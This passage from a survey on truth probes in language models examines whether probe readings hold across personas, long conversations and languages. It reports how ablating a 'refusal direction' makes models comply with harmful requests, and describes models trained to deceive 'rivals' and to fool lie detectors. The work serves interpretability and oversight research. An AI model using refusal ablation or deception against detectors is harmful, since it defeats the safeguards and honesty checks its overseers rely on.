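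In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) repeated the probing on 12 Pythia and Llama-2 models and tested how changes to the prompt affected accuracy. They inserted ten random tokens, added a statement from an unrelated story, specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, or revealed what the character had believed at the start. For the character's belief, only the last change generally raised accuracy. The others generally lowered it, even specifying the end of the story, which was meant to remove an ambiguity about time. For the all-knowing view, accuracy stayed high under every change and fell only to about 95% with the unrelated statement.

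This favours the invariance proposal, which relies on the model's representation of truth changing less than its representations of opinions that could be mistaken for truth. The all-knowing probes also worked on both versions of the story, so the character's belief had little effect on how they classified a statement.

However, working out what Noor believes is harder than working out what is in the pitcher, because it also depends on what she saw. Even a Pythia model with 70 million parameters reached 95% on the all-knowing view, and that information usually appeared in the first layers. A probe on such early layers may be using a cue much simpler than truth, such as whether the statement names the milk that the story mentioned last. The all-knowing view may therefore have been steadier because it was easier to compute. Common belief could be easy to compute too, so this kind of steadiness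 wouldn't single out truth.

"True" here means only true within the story, since the milk is fictional. These probes show that a model can separate what happens in a story from what a character thinks, but not that it has a truth reading for facts about the real world.

### Truth as the opinion of a reliable speaker

The discussion so far has treated truth and opinion as separate things for a model to represent. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that a model may tell true statements from false ones by modelling speakers. Its training text comes from many writers, some far more reliable than others, and the reliable ones share features such as a formal style. The model could group them into a single "truthful persona" and infer from the context whether the current writer belongs to that group.

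Two of their findings fit this hypothesis. A probe could predict whether a model would answer a question truthfully before the model began answering. Fine-tuning a model on true answers to some questions also made its answers more truthful on topics outside the fine-tuning data.

The hypothesis implies at least two features that a search could mistake for truth. One represents whether the current speaker is reliable. It changes with the speaker but is the same for everything that speaker says, so requiring invariance would remove it. The other represents what a reliable speaker would say about a claim. It should stay the same whoever is talking, so requiring invariance would not remove it. It would be right whenever reliable writers are right, but wrong in every environment on a claim that most of them get wrong.

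### Fifteen historical personas

A stricter test has the model play someone who disagrees with modern knowledge. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used 15 personas: ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical people of a given era. For each persona, they collected two sets of false claims on the same topics, one the persona would have believed and one it would have rejected. One claim Darwin would have believed is that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves.

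Every claim in both sets is false, so a reading that depends only on truth should behave the same way on both, while one that depends on the persona's beliefs should rise for the claims the persona believes.

Sturgeon and colleagues changed the models in five ways:

- a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) describing the character
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, which never give the name
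- fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character
- Open Character Training, a longer procedure that trains a model on a written description of the character's outlook and then on its own reflections in character
- fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations

The last one serves as a comparison and doesn't create a historical persona. Its claims also differ, and include denials of historical atrocities. The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, with a probe fitted on Marks and Tegmark's simple true and false statements. The models adopted the characters. With only the system prompt, Llama answered every question about its identity as the persona would.

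To compare models, Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. The table shows how far false claims moved towards "true" on this scale, and how often the model behaved as if it believed them. In one behavioural test, the model asserted the claim and the user then replied that many experts disagreed. In the other, the model answered a further question whose answer depended on the claim.

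| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Ordinary fine-tuning changed what the model said much more than it changed the probe's reading. After this training, the false claims that the persona believed averaged 0.43, while true statements it also accepted averaged 0.86. Training had added only 0.05, so these falsehoods, which educated people once believed, must have averaged about 0.38 before any role-play, already more than a third of the way to "true". The probe therefore responds to more than truth, perhaps to how plausible a claim sounds.

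The personas did change how the claims they believed scored relative to the claims they rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues measured this by subtracting the change in the rejected claims' score from the change in the believed claims' score. Suppose both sets start at −2, and the role-play lowers the believed claims to −3 and the rejected ones to −3.9. Both sets now look more false, but the believed claims have fallen by 0.9 less, so the difference is 0.9. The measured difference, on the probe's original scale, was 0.93 for fine-tuning, 0.86 for the system prompt, 0.56 for Open Character Training and 0.46 for 32 biographical facts. It was positive for all 15 personas with both the system prompt and fine-tuning.

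The figure of 0.93 and the shift of 0.05 are on different scales, and only the 0.93 compares the two sets of claims, so they do not conflict. The 0.93 also depends on the probe. When Sturgeon and colleagues refitted the probe to each trained model and used a scale from 0 to 1, the difference disappeared for ordinary fine-tuning (−0.03) but remained at 0.20 for Open Character Training. So the original direction picks up some of the persona's opinion, and refitting largely avoids this after ordinary fine-tuning, but not after the deeper Open Character Training.

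The persona's opinion also seems to have its own direction. A probe fitted to separate the claims the persona believes from those it rejects was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe (cosine similarity −0.003).

Emergent misalignment moved the readings further than role-play did, even when Sturgeon and colleagues trained the characters with the same procedure and number of examples. They suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world. This matters for the invariance argument because training can alter the reading of a false claim even if a prompt hardly does.

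Whether these results support invariance depends on the kind of invariance. The exact readings change, though mostly by small amounts for prompts and ordinary fine-tuning. Chat formatting causes a separate problem. The probe's direction, learned from plain text, still ranked true chat-formatted statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.92 in Llama, but all the scores had shifted, so the threshold did not carry over.

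### Testing lie detectors on conspiracy theorists and wizards

Sturgeon and colleagues put each claim in the user's message, so the persona read the claim rather than asserting it. They got similar results when they placed claims in the model's own reply, but they had still written those claims themselves. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, instead collected false answers that models had produced themselves while playing a character.

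Von Klinski and colleagues used 15 personas: real-world types such as a flat-earther, fictional characters such as a wizard from *Harry Potter*, and historical figures such as a medieval physician. Each persona answered about 100 yes-or-no questions on which it disagreed with the facts, and the same model also answered as a helpful assistant. The researchers kept only questions that the assistant got right, and counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the assistant's usual answer, whatever the persona believed. This gave 8,916 answers from three models.

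They tested eight existing probes in two ways. In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. True answers therefore always came after the assistant's prompt and false answers came after a persona's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second test, both answers followed the same persona prompt, so only the answer differed.

The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for some existing probes, an adapted version of one of them, and a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed. The last column is from a separate test in which the user asks for an answer in square brackets. The correct answer is in round brackets and the wrong one is in square brackets, so the correct answer breaks the instruction.

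| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts in plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Simple facts in chat format (adapted) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
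| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The "Did you lie?" probe seemed to work until both answers followed the same prompt. It then usually ranked the persona's false answer above the true one. As the last column suggests, a probe can easily detect instruction-following instead of honesty, because models learn both in training. When the model plays a flat-earther, only the false answer follows its instructions.

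Another test separated a persona's belief from its instructions. The prompt said that a character privately believed something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but might or might not express it. Several probes were unaffected, with an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00. The plain-text truth probe reached only 0.62, so training on simple facts alone did not make it insensitive to a character's beliefs.

The new probe was trained on ordinary facts and their negations, plus questions where the system prompt told the model to give the wrong answer. These questions play the same role as the contrarian speaker in the earlier four-proposition example, because truth and obedience have opposite labels in them. The resulting direction worked for 15 personas absent from its training data. Its AUROC was at least 0.90 on all three models in both persona tests.

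For short role-play prompts, this is good evidence for premise 2. There is a direction along which true answers score above false ones, even when the model is playing someone who rejects the true answers. This goes further than Mallen and colleagues' work on quirky models, where a probe fitted with one name in the prompt often worked with the other. The personas here are varied and hold their own systems of false belief. But von Klinski and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each persona and then averaged, so they did not test whether one threshold works for all of them.

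These studies also used labels. A search without labels could use the same prompts and answers. It would pair each answer under an ordinary prompt with the same answer under the instruction to be wrong, and require both to get the same score. That should rule out scores that track whether the model is obeying the instruction, but not scores that track whether an answer is commonly believed.

Passing all the extra tests did not guarantee success either. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the tests for instructions, persona belief and answer likelihood, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the same persona prompt. Some other distractor must have caused the low score, but von Klinski and colleagues have not identified it.

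### When the subject of the conversation flips

Longer conversations had a larger effect than short prompts. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested Gemma 3 27B on yes-or-no questions after various conversations. For each question they recorded the activation at "Yes" and at "No", and calculated a margin,

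Σ [score of the correct answer − score of the incorrect answer],

where Σ means adding up over all the questions. If the correct answer to a question scores 2 and the incorrect one −1, that question contributes 3. If the scores later become −1 and 1.5, it contributes −2.5, and the probe now prefers the wrong answer.

Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day", so it should give the opposite of the real answer, and showed it two examples. This reversed the readings of a probe fitted without any preceding text. They concluded that the probe might have learned which answer was expected rather than which was true. For the remaining experiments, they therefore fitted it on questions with and without the opposite-day conversation, using factually correct labels in both cases.

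The improved probe still failed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed whether it was conscious. In another, it described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. The margin became negative for questions about the conversation's subject, while readings for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, stayed roughly the same.

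The model's answers changed in much the same way. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. Replaying a script written by someone else had a similar effect to having the model write its own side of the conversation.

Two further experiments suggest that the model's role affects the readings more than the content does. When the model played both sides of an argument about its own consciousness, the readings swung as it switched sides. When it wrote a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, they barely changed. A story about a conscious language model with the same name changed them more, but still much less than the conversations did. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the readings follow the role the model is playing rather than a lasting change in what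 it knows.

The consciousness questions are a doubtful test of premise 1. In a role-play, the "you" in "Do you experience qualia?" might refer to the character, so a good truth reading could change with the speaker, as it could for "I am hungry". People also disagree about the right answer for a language model. The readings also reversed in the conversation about chakras, which avoids much of this difficulty.

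CCS did worse than the probe fitted with labels. It usually identified correct answers better than chance with no preceding conversation, and worse than chance on questions about the subject of a long one. After long conversations, it was also unreliable on general questions, where the probe fitted with labels still worked.

### Which claims the speakers disagree about

The reversal in the chakra conversation would be hard to repair. One correction per environment was enough in the earlier arithmetic for shifted and reversed scores, but in this conversation the probe scores general facts correctly and claims about chakras backwards. Reversing the direction for the whole conversation would correct the scores for the chakra claims but make the scores for the general facts wrong.

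An invariance search could also miss this reversal if it compared only general facts across speakers, because this direction would look stable on them. The reversal appears only in claims disputed in the role-play, which are also the only claims that can separate truth from the speaker's opinion. A test across speakers therefore has to use claims they disagree about, even though the truth reading is least reliable there.

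The new probe from von Klinski and colleagues worked on disputed claims. The contrast with Lampinen and colleagues' probe is puzzling because both probes learned from examples where the model had to give wrong answers, and both groups tested Gemma 3 27B. One difference is that von Klinski and colleagues set up each persona with a short prompt and asked a single question, while the conversations showed the model repeatedly speaking in its role. The two groups also read the activation at different positions. Lampinen and colleagues read it at the word "Yes" or "No", and von Klinski and colleagues read it after a complete sentence, where the model had more opportunity to evaluate the claim. Testing the new probe on the chakra conversation would help show which difference matters, and von Klinski and colleagues propose longer conversations as a next step.

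A direction that also stayed fixed in those conversations could still represent either the truth or the assistant's opinion. The lie-detector test used only questions that the helpful assistant answered correctly, so "true" and "what the assistant would normally say" had identical labels. The assistant is itself a persona that models learn in training, and its opinions could stay fixed while the model plays a flat-earther. Ying and colleagues' probes mostly failed to carry over from simple truths to a model pretending to be dishonest, but that doesn't settle the question either, because the labels there described honesty. Questions that the assistant reliably gets wrong could distinguish its opinion from the truth, but von Klinski and colleagues removed them because they wanted to detect knowledge that the model demonstrably has.

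## Does the truth direction carry over between languages?

Translation changes the wording of a claim but keeps its meaning, whereas giving a model a new persona changes its opinions and can leave the wording the same. The Arabic for "Paris is in France" shares no letters with the English and has different tokens, and Arabic often uses a different word order. A probe that relied on particular words or spellings should fail on the translation, so translation looks like one of the strongest tests of a truth direction.

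Translation changes the language of a sentence, which is a prominent feature in language models. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained linear probes to recognise which of five languages a sentence was in. Across six models, accuracy was close to chance before the first layer and usually above 90% from then on. An unsupervised search for truth on text in several languages could easily find this feature instead if it did not require invariance across languages.

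Translation also preserves features other than truth. A long, cautious answer usually stays long and cautious, "Paris" and "France" still appear together, and a misconception may be popular in both languages.

The most direct test would be to fit a probe on statements in one language and apply it unchanged to their translations. Few researchers have published such a test, so most of the evidence is indirect. It also matters whether the probe is used to classify statements supplied by the researcher or to detect errors in the model's own answers. A supplied statement keeps its truth value in translation, but a model may answer a translated question differently, so the probe would be classifying two different claims.

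### Supplied statements in eight languages

Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, used 1,500 claims, half of them true, in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. They asked eight models whether each claim was true or false. They also fitted a separate linear probe for each language on half of the claims and tested it on the other half. The table gives the AUROC of the models' verdicts and of the probes:

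| Model | Verdict, English | Verdict, other languages | Probe, English | Probe, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.857 | 0.740 | 0.923 | 0.893 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.834 | 0.704 | 0.927 | 0.857 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.885 | 0.879 | 0.935 | 0.931 |
| Llama-70B | 0.879 | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.935 |
| Average of all eight | 0.870 | 0.823 | 0.935 | 0.910 |

Outside English, the probes lost less accuracy than the model's verdicts did. The gap was largest for Arabic in Llama-3B, where the verdicts were barely better than chance (0.523) but the probe reached 0.871. The activations therefore contained information that the model did not use in its answer, and the probe was not simply detecting the answer.

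Each language had its own probe, as in Haller and colleagues' tests on translations, so these results do not show that the languages share a direction. A model that represented truth in an unrelated way in each language could produce the same results.

The verdicts are more informative about whether languages share a direction. A verdict is the difference between the model's output scores for "TRUE" and "FALSE", which is a score along a fixed direction in the last layer. Ahmad and colleagues used the same English answer words throughout, so this direction was the same for every language. In the two largest models in the table, it worked nearly as well in the other languages as in English. But the model uses this direction to give its answer, so it may track what the model will say rather than what is true.

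In the smaller models, the information seems to lie along different directions in different languages. Ahmad and colleagues illustrate this with four invented claims:

| Claim | English | Arabic | Arabic minus its average | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (2, 1) | (4, 7) | (−1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| True | (2, −1) | (6, 7) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| False | (−2, 1) | (4, 3) | (−1, −2) | (−2, 1) |
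| False | (−2, −1) | (6, 3) | (1, −2) | (−2, −1) |

A probe that uses the first number separates the true English claims from the false ones perfectly. In Arabic, it gives the true claims 4 and 6 and the false claims the same values, so it can't tell them apart. A new probe fitted on the Arabic activations would use the second number and classify every claim correctly.

Their correction method, RoSh, applies the same idea to real activations. If h is an activation for an Arabic claim, the method replaces it with

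(h − μ_Arabic)R + μ_English,

where each μ is the average activation for a language and R is the rotation that brings the Arabic activations as close as possible to those of the same claims in English (R may also include a reflection). The researchers applied this at three layers. The average AUROC of the verdicts outside English rose from 0.823 to 0.859, and Arabic in Llama-3B rose from 0.523 to 0.841. Fitting the rotation on randomly paired claims instead lowered the average to 0.621, so the correct pairing was essential.

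This is evidence that claims have a similar arrangement in each language but a different orientation. It doesn't single out truth, because the rotation uses no truth labels (they only helped to choose the layers) and aligns whatever the paired claims have in common, which could include how widely people believe them.

The angle between two directions is again a poor guide. Ahmad and colleagues first explained the weak verdicts by saying that the truth direction in languages other than English was almost perpendicular to the direction the output uses. They withdrew this explanation after finding an angle close to 90 degrees in English too. Even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with 4,096 dimensions, where the cosine between two of them typically differs from zero by only about 1/√4096, or 0.016.

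The claims are also rather narrow. The paper describes them as a mixture of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts, but every claim follows one of 18 templates, and nearly three quarters concern twin cities, shared borders or official languages. No template contains a negation. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting that two names are associated, as early-layer probes seemed to do for "Paris" and "France".

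### French, Bangla and Amharic

In *MultiHaluDet*, Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) trained a detector to tell correct answers to questions from incorrect ones. They call it a detector of hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), but they supplied the answers instead of having the probed model write them. They used a language model to translate two English datasets. On one dataset, the detector's AUROC with Mistral-7B was 0.984 in English, 0.962 in French, 0.891 in Bangla and 0.785 in Amharic. The languages ranked in the same order with Llama 2 7B and on the second dataset.

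The detector takes statistics of the activations at each layer, such as their size and spread, along with information about the model's next-word probabilities, and passes them through a neural network and several other classifiers. It does not use a truth direction, and it could find signs of uncertainty that have little to do with a shared representation of truth. Alvi and colleagues present the results as transfer between languages, but do not specify whether the detector they tested on Amharic was trained only on English examples.

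Another weakness of the second dataset is that its correct answers came from an existing quiz collection, while a small language model wrote the incorrect ones. The detector might have learned to recognise that model's style, and differences such as length could easily survive translation. Both models had seen much less text in Amharic than in French, so the decline from French to Amharic still suggests that a detector has less information to use in a language the model knows poorly.

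### Errors in answers to Hindi, English and Hinglish questions

Many people in India mix Hindi and English in the same sentence, which is called Hinglish. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, tested whether a probe fitted on answers in one language could detect errors in answers to Hinglish questions. Three models answered questions about short passages, and Singh counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer. "Correct" therefore meant matching the passage, which is a narrower standard than truth.

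Singh created the Hinglish questions and passages from the Hindi ones, using a dictionary to replace up to about 40% of the content words with English and keeping the Hindi grammar. The probes read activations either just before the answer or at its end. The table gives their AUROC:

| Model and position | English probe on English | English probe on Hinglish | Hindi probe on Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|
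| Llama-3.1-8B, before answer | 0.769 | 0.898 | 0.953 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, end of answer | 0.811 | 0.924 | 0.963 |
| Mistral-7B, before answer | 0.755 | 0.917 | 0.939 |
| Mistral-7B, end of answer | 0.894 | 0.939 | 0.991 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before answer | 0.771 | 0.876 | 0.943 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, end of answer | 0.837 | 0.934 | 0.964 |

The Hindi probes did better than the English ones in all six comparisons. Singh suggests that they benefited from the shared grammar and script. They had also been trained on answers to the same questions, before the word replacements, so the test closely resembled their training data.

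Strangely, every English probe did better on Hinglish than on English. If the probes had only learned to recognise correct English answers, we would expect them to do worse in another language. The Hinglish labels may have been easier to predict. Llama answered 86% of the English questions correctly but only 24% of the Hinglish ones, and Mistral's accuracy fell from 61% to under 1%. A probe might do well by detecting that the model had failed to parse the question. It might even detect the language of the answer, since an English answer would share few words with a Hindi reference and so would usually be marked wrong.

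Mistral's 0.991 is also less reliable than it looks, because it depends on at most 22 correct answers among the 2,242 Hinglish items. Singh does not report transfer between English and Hindi, so the results show only that some signal of error carries over to an artificial mixture of the two.

### Statements that models accept in one language and reject in another

Studies of models' answers show how often there is a stable judgement for a probe to find. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SWORD*, took 500 facts from the public database Wikidata and made false versions by replacing the subject or the object. They then asked five models to judge the statements in eight languages. For Llama 3.1 8B, with replacements taken from similar facts, the results included:

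| Language | True statements accepted | False statements rejected, subject replaced | False statements rejected, object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| German | 85% | 56% | 58% |
| Korean | 88% | 29% | 30% |
| Japanese | 88% | 30% | 23% |

The model accepted most statements in Korean and Japanese, whether true or false, so a test with only true statements would make these look like its best languages. Qwen3-14B had the opposite tendency and accepted only 22% of true statements in Korean. These tendencies resemble the shifted scores in the earlier English and French example, where translation preserved the ranking of statements but not the threshold. We can't tell how much of the ranking survived in this case, because the verdicts are only "true" or "false", without scores.

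The gap between European and Asian languages was smaller in Mistral Nemo and absent in Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Gemini may have had an advantage because it wrote the statements. Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Korean or Japanese, so a probe that accurately tracked its beliefs might give different readings for the same false statement in German and Korean. But Park and colleagues did not probe the activations, which could also contain the right answer, as they did for Arabic in Llama-3B.

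The differences between languages were smaller in the professional translation of TruthfulQA. The average share of truthful answers fell from 76.5% in English to 55.1% in Basque, but Spanish (72.2%), Catalan (69.1%) and Galician (67.1%) were closer to English. Calvo Figueras and colleagues had expected larger differences. The gap also depended on the model. Gemma 2 27B's share fell from 84.0% in English to 73.1% in Basque, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 71.0% to 40.6%.

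Models did better on the 288 questions about universal matters, such as why chameleons change colour, than on the 529 whose answers depend on a place or time. Some models gave truthful answers to nearly 90% of the universal questions. These questions also suit a test of invariance better, because a claim about chameleons is clearly still the same claim after translation.

Calvo Figueras and colleagues also tested a machine translation of the questions, and the average for each language stayed within about one percentage point of the result for the professional translation. But between the two translations into the same language, about 100 of the 817 answers, or one in eight, changed from truthful to untruthful or the reverse, sometimes because of a single synonym. So when a model answers differently in Spanish and Basque, the cause may be the choice of words rather than the language.

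### Agreeing on the same mistakes

Ahmad and colleagues point out that simply counting agreement between languages would reward a model for making the same mistake in both. They therefore take only the claims that a model judges correctly in English and calculate what share it also judges correctly in the other language. This share averaged 84% before their correction and 88% after it. The measure leaves out shared mistakes, so it can't reveal them, and it requires labels.

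An invariance search without labels has only the agreement to go on. Suppose two probes judge ten claims in English and Basque:

| Probe | Correct in English | Correct in Basque | Same answer in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | the same 6 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 8 |

Probe B is more accurate in both languages, but the search would select probe A. Probe A might be tracking popular belief and making its four errors on claims that most people get wrong. Translating the claims would reveal this only if popular opinion differed between speakers of the two languages and the feature changed with it.

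### Missing knowledge and English-like representations

Probe B could also measure the model's beliefs perfectly if the model had never learned two of the facts in Basque. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that about 0.026 of the 0.046 AUROC gap between English and the other languages comes from weaker information in the activations, and the rest from the model's failure to use the information that is there.

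Park and colleagues tried to limit the effect of missing knowledge by using only facts whose subject, property and object have names in all eight languages. A stricter filter would keep only claims that the model judges correctly in both languages. But that would remove every misconception the model holds, leaving no way to distinguish truth from the model's answer.

Conversely, a model may convert other languages into something close to English before evaluating a claim. Agreement between French and English would then be weaker evidence, because the model would be repeating much the same evaluation. Ahmad and colleagues cite earlier research in which the middle layers of Llama 2 favoured English equivalents of the words it was about to produce. Park and colleagues gave all their instructions in English because of a similar finding, that multilingual models do much of their reasoning in representations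 closest to English.

Kim and Lee looked for the influence of training data in the directions that distinguish languages. They matched every token in a model's vocabulary to the most similar language direction. In models trained mostly on English, 69% of the tokens matched to English were English, but only 4% of those matched to Chinese were Chinese. In models trained on more Chinese text, the figure for Chinese was 16%. However, those models may also have more Chinese tokens in their vocabularies, which would raise the figure even if tokens were matched at random. That makes this result weaker evidence than the research on Llama 2's middle layers.

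An English-like representation shared across languages would support premise 2 of the invariance argument, because the model would need only one reading of truth. But it would undermine premise 3, since other features computed from that representation would also be stable across languages. Misconceptions common in English text could spread to every language, and directions for refusal and grammaticality also seem to carry over. Adding languages would then provide few independent checks. Languages that a model processes more separately would provide more independent checks, but the model may know less in them.

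None of these studies applied a frozen truth probe to the same supplied claims in a second language, so there is little direct evidence that the truth direction is invariant across languages, and even less that its readings are. A better test would use a model that knows both languages well, and would include negated statements and misconceptions, especially ones common among speakers of only one of the languages. Comparing each claim's score with its translation's score would show whether the reading stays the same, and comparing the scores with truth labels would show whether the reading is correct.

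## Features other than truth that are just as invariant

Premise 3 of the invariance argument requires every distractor to change in at least one environment. Whether the model would refuse a request and whether a sentence is grammatical have little to do with truth, and researchers have tested how well both features carry over between languages.

### Refusal across languages

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. To find a refusal direction, researchers subtract a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. They can then remove the direction by subtracting each activation's component along it. The models then usually comply with harmful requests.

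Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the refusal direction in 14 languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. Removing a direction computed from English requests also disabled refusal in the other languages, and directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai requests had the same effect. The directions were roughly parallel across languages, although models often separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. The removal results are strong evidence of a shared direction because they show that it affects what the model does.

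"Safety-aligned" languages are those in which a model reliably refuses harmful requests to begin with. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added three languages with less text available for training and repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The table gives the share of harmful requests with which the model complied:

| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
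|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 25% | 88% | 92% |
| From English | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| From Belarusian | 93% | 96% | 90% | 97% |
| From Bashkir | 6% | 44% | 72% | 85% |
| From Tajik | 33% | 72% | 89% | 92% |

The directions from English and Belarusian worked almost everywhere. The Bashkir direction had hardly any effect on English requests, and removing it made the model comply less often in Bashkir. The model rarely refused anything in Bashkir, so the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests may have had little to do with refusal. The choice of layer may also matter, because the Bashkir and English directions were almost at right angles at the layer Ivanova used but more similar several layers later.

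A truth direction could behave the same way. One fitted in English might work both in English and in a language the model knows poorly, while one fitted in that language might fail in others. Ivanova's evidence comes from one model and from machine translations, which Ivanova checked using knowledge of related languages.

### Grammar across languages

In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) looked for a direction that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models. They computed it as a difference between averages, like the refusal direction, using examples from linguistics papers and a textbook. They tested it on 67 sets of sentences, each with its own kind of error. It did clearly better than chance on 94% of the sets in Qwen3-14B but on only 13% in the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters.

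When Li and Kim fitted the direction on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, no model's average accuracy fell by more than about three percentage points, so the direction was not just tracking how probable the text was.

They then applied the English-fitted directions to German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese in the five models with the strongest results. Performance dropped little in the Llama models but a great deal in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. So some models encode grammaticality in much the same way across languages, while others do so only in part.

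*The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) shows how hard such results are to interpret. In a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters, grammar probes transferred less well between languages whose syntax differed more (a correlation of −0.66 across 17 languages). But the probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, four of the five most unusual languages in the sample, were no better than guessing even in their own language. Without these four languages, the correlation was −0.47. Leaving them out also narrows the range of syntactic differences, so it is unclear how much of the decline comes from failed probes.

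Truth probes face the same difficulty. If an English probe fails on Amharic, a researcher should first check whether a probe fitted on Amharic works there. Rahbar also warns against treating every pair of languages as a separate observation. The 17 languages form 272 ordered pairs, and counting these as independent made an unconvincing effect of language distance on steering (p = 0.155) look strong (p = 0.0006).

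### Can refusal or grammar pass for truth?

A feature can mislead a search based on contrast pairs only if it is stable and has opposite values for the two halves of a pair. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" are both harmless and grammatical, so neither refusal nor grammar separates them.

Harmfulness can still correlate with truth value if one answer is more dangerous than the other. For the question "Is it safe to mix bleach with ammonia?", the false answer is also the harmful one. In a dataset of such questions, a feature for harmful content could separate true answers from false ones almost as well as a truth feature, and it would do so in every language. Questions whose correct answers are dangerous, such as how much of a poison is lethal, would distinguish the two features.

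A search for truth can pick out grammar instead when a question is badly written. In "The largest living bird is an ostrich" and "The largest living bird is an penguin", only the true sentence has the right article. Translation would probably expose this mistake, because a French translator would give each noun its correct article.

Grammar is a weak distractor on true and false statements. Li and Kim tested their grammar directions on other contrasts, including Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements, the plausibility of events and how easy a sentence is to picture. The directions worked on about 11% of these combinations, compared with 56% when they were fitted on one kind of grammatical error and tested on another. Directions fitted on the other contrasts worked on grammar about as rarely.

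A stable feature combined with the answer is more of a concern, as the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment showed. A model could similarly have a direction that is high for "Yes" after a harmful question and for "No" after a harmless one. Harmfulness doesn't change in translation, so this direction could also pass an invariance test. Nobody has shown that models represent this combination.

### Distractors that usually agree with truth

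Some features reverse when the answer does and also agree with truth on most questions:

| Distractor | Why it usually agrees with truth | Where it differs |
|---|---|---|
| What most people believe | Most people are right about ordinary facts | Popular misconceptions and surprising facts |
| What a human evaluator would accept | Evaluators reject the errors they notice | Errors that evaluators miss |
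| The answer the task prescribes | Most tasks ask for the correct answer | Tasks that request or reward a false one |

In the earlier example with four propositions, common belief had the same reading in every environment. Whether an evaluator would accept a claim may be just as stable. Burns and colleagues worried about training that rewards models for text that evaluators rate highly, and a model trained this way would benefit from representing which claims evaluators will accept.

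An evaluator's verdict can differ from common belief. Most people have no opinion about the product of 3,847 and 6,219, but an evaluator who checks only the approximate size and the last digit would accept 23,934,493 (the correct answer is 23,924,493). The same evaluator might reject the popular misconception that people use only 10% of their brains. A test on popular misconceptions could therefore rule out that a probe tracks common belief without ruling out that it tracks the evaluator's verdict.

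Labels from the same evaluators cannot separate their verdict from the truth, because the labels contain their mistakes too.

### Telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite

*The Truth Was Never Gone*, by Dylan Jayabahu, is about the third distractor in the table. It uses a game in which a prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model should tell the truth if the user claims to be an ally, and give the opposite answer if the user claims to be a rival. Each prompt sets a new code, such as K for 1 and L for 0, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting which letter comes next.

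| User | True answer | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

This is a clear case of aliasing. On ally trials, the true answer and the prescribed answer are identical, so fitting a probe to either one gives the same probe. On rival trials, the two answers are opposites. If the probe ranks a pair of trials correctly by one label, it ranks them wrongly by the other, so its AUROCs for the two labels must add up to one.

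Jayabahu trained some models by rewarding truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals, and simply instructed others to deceive rivals. The table gives the AUROC for the true bit on rival trials, using activations from the last layer:

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on ally trials | Probe fitted on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
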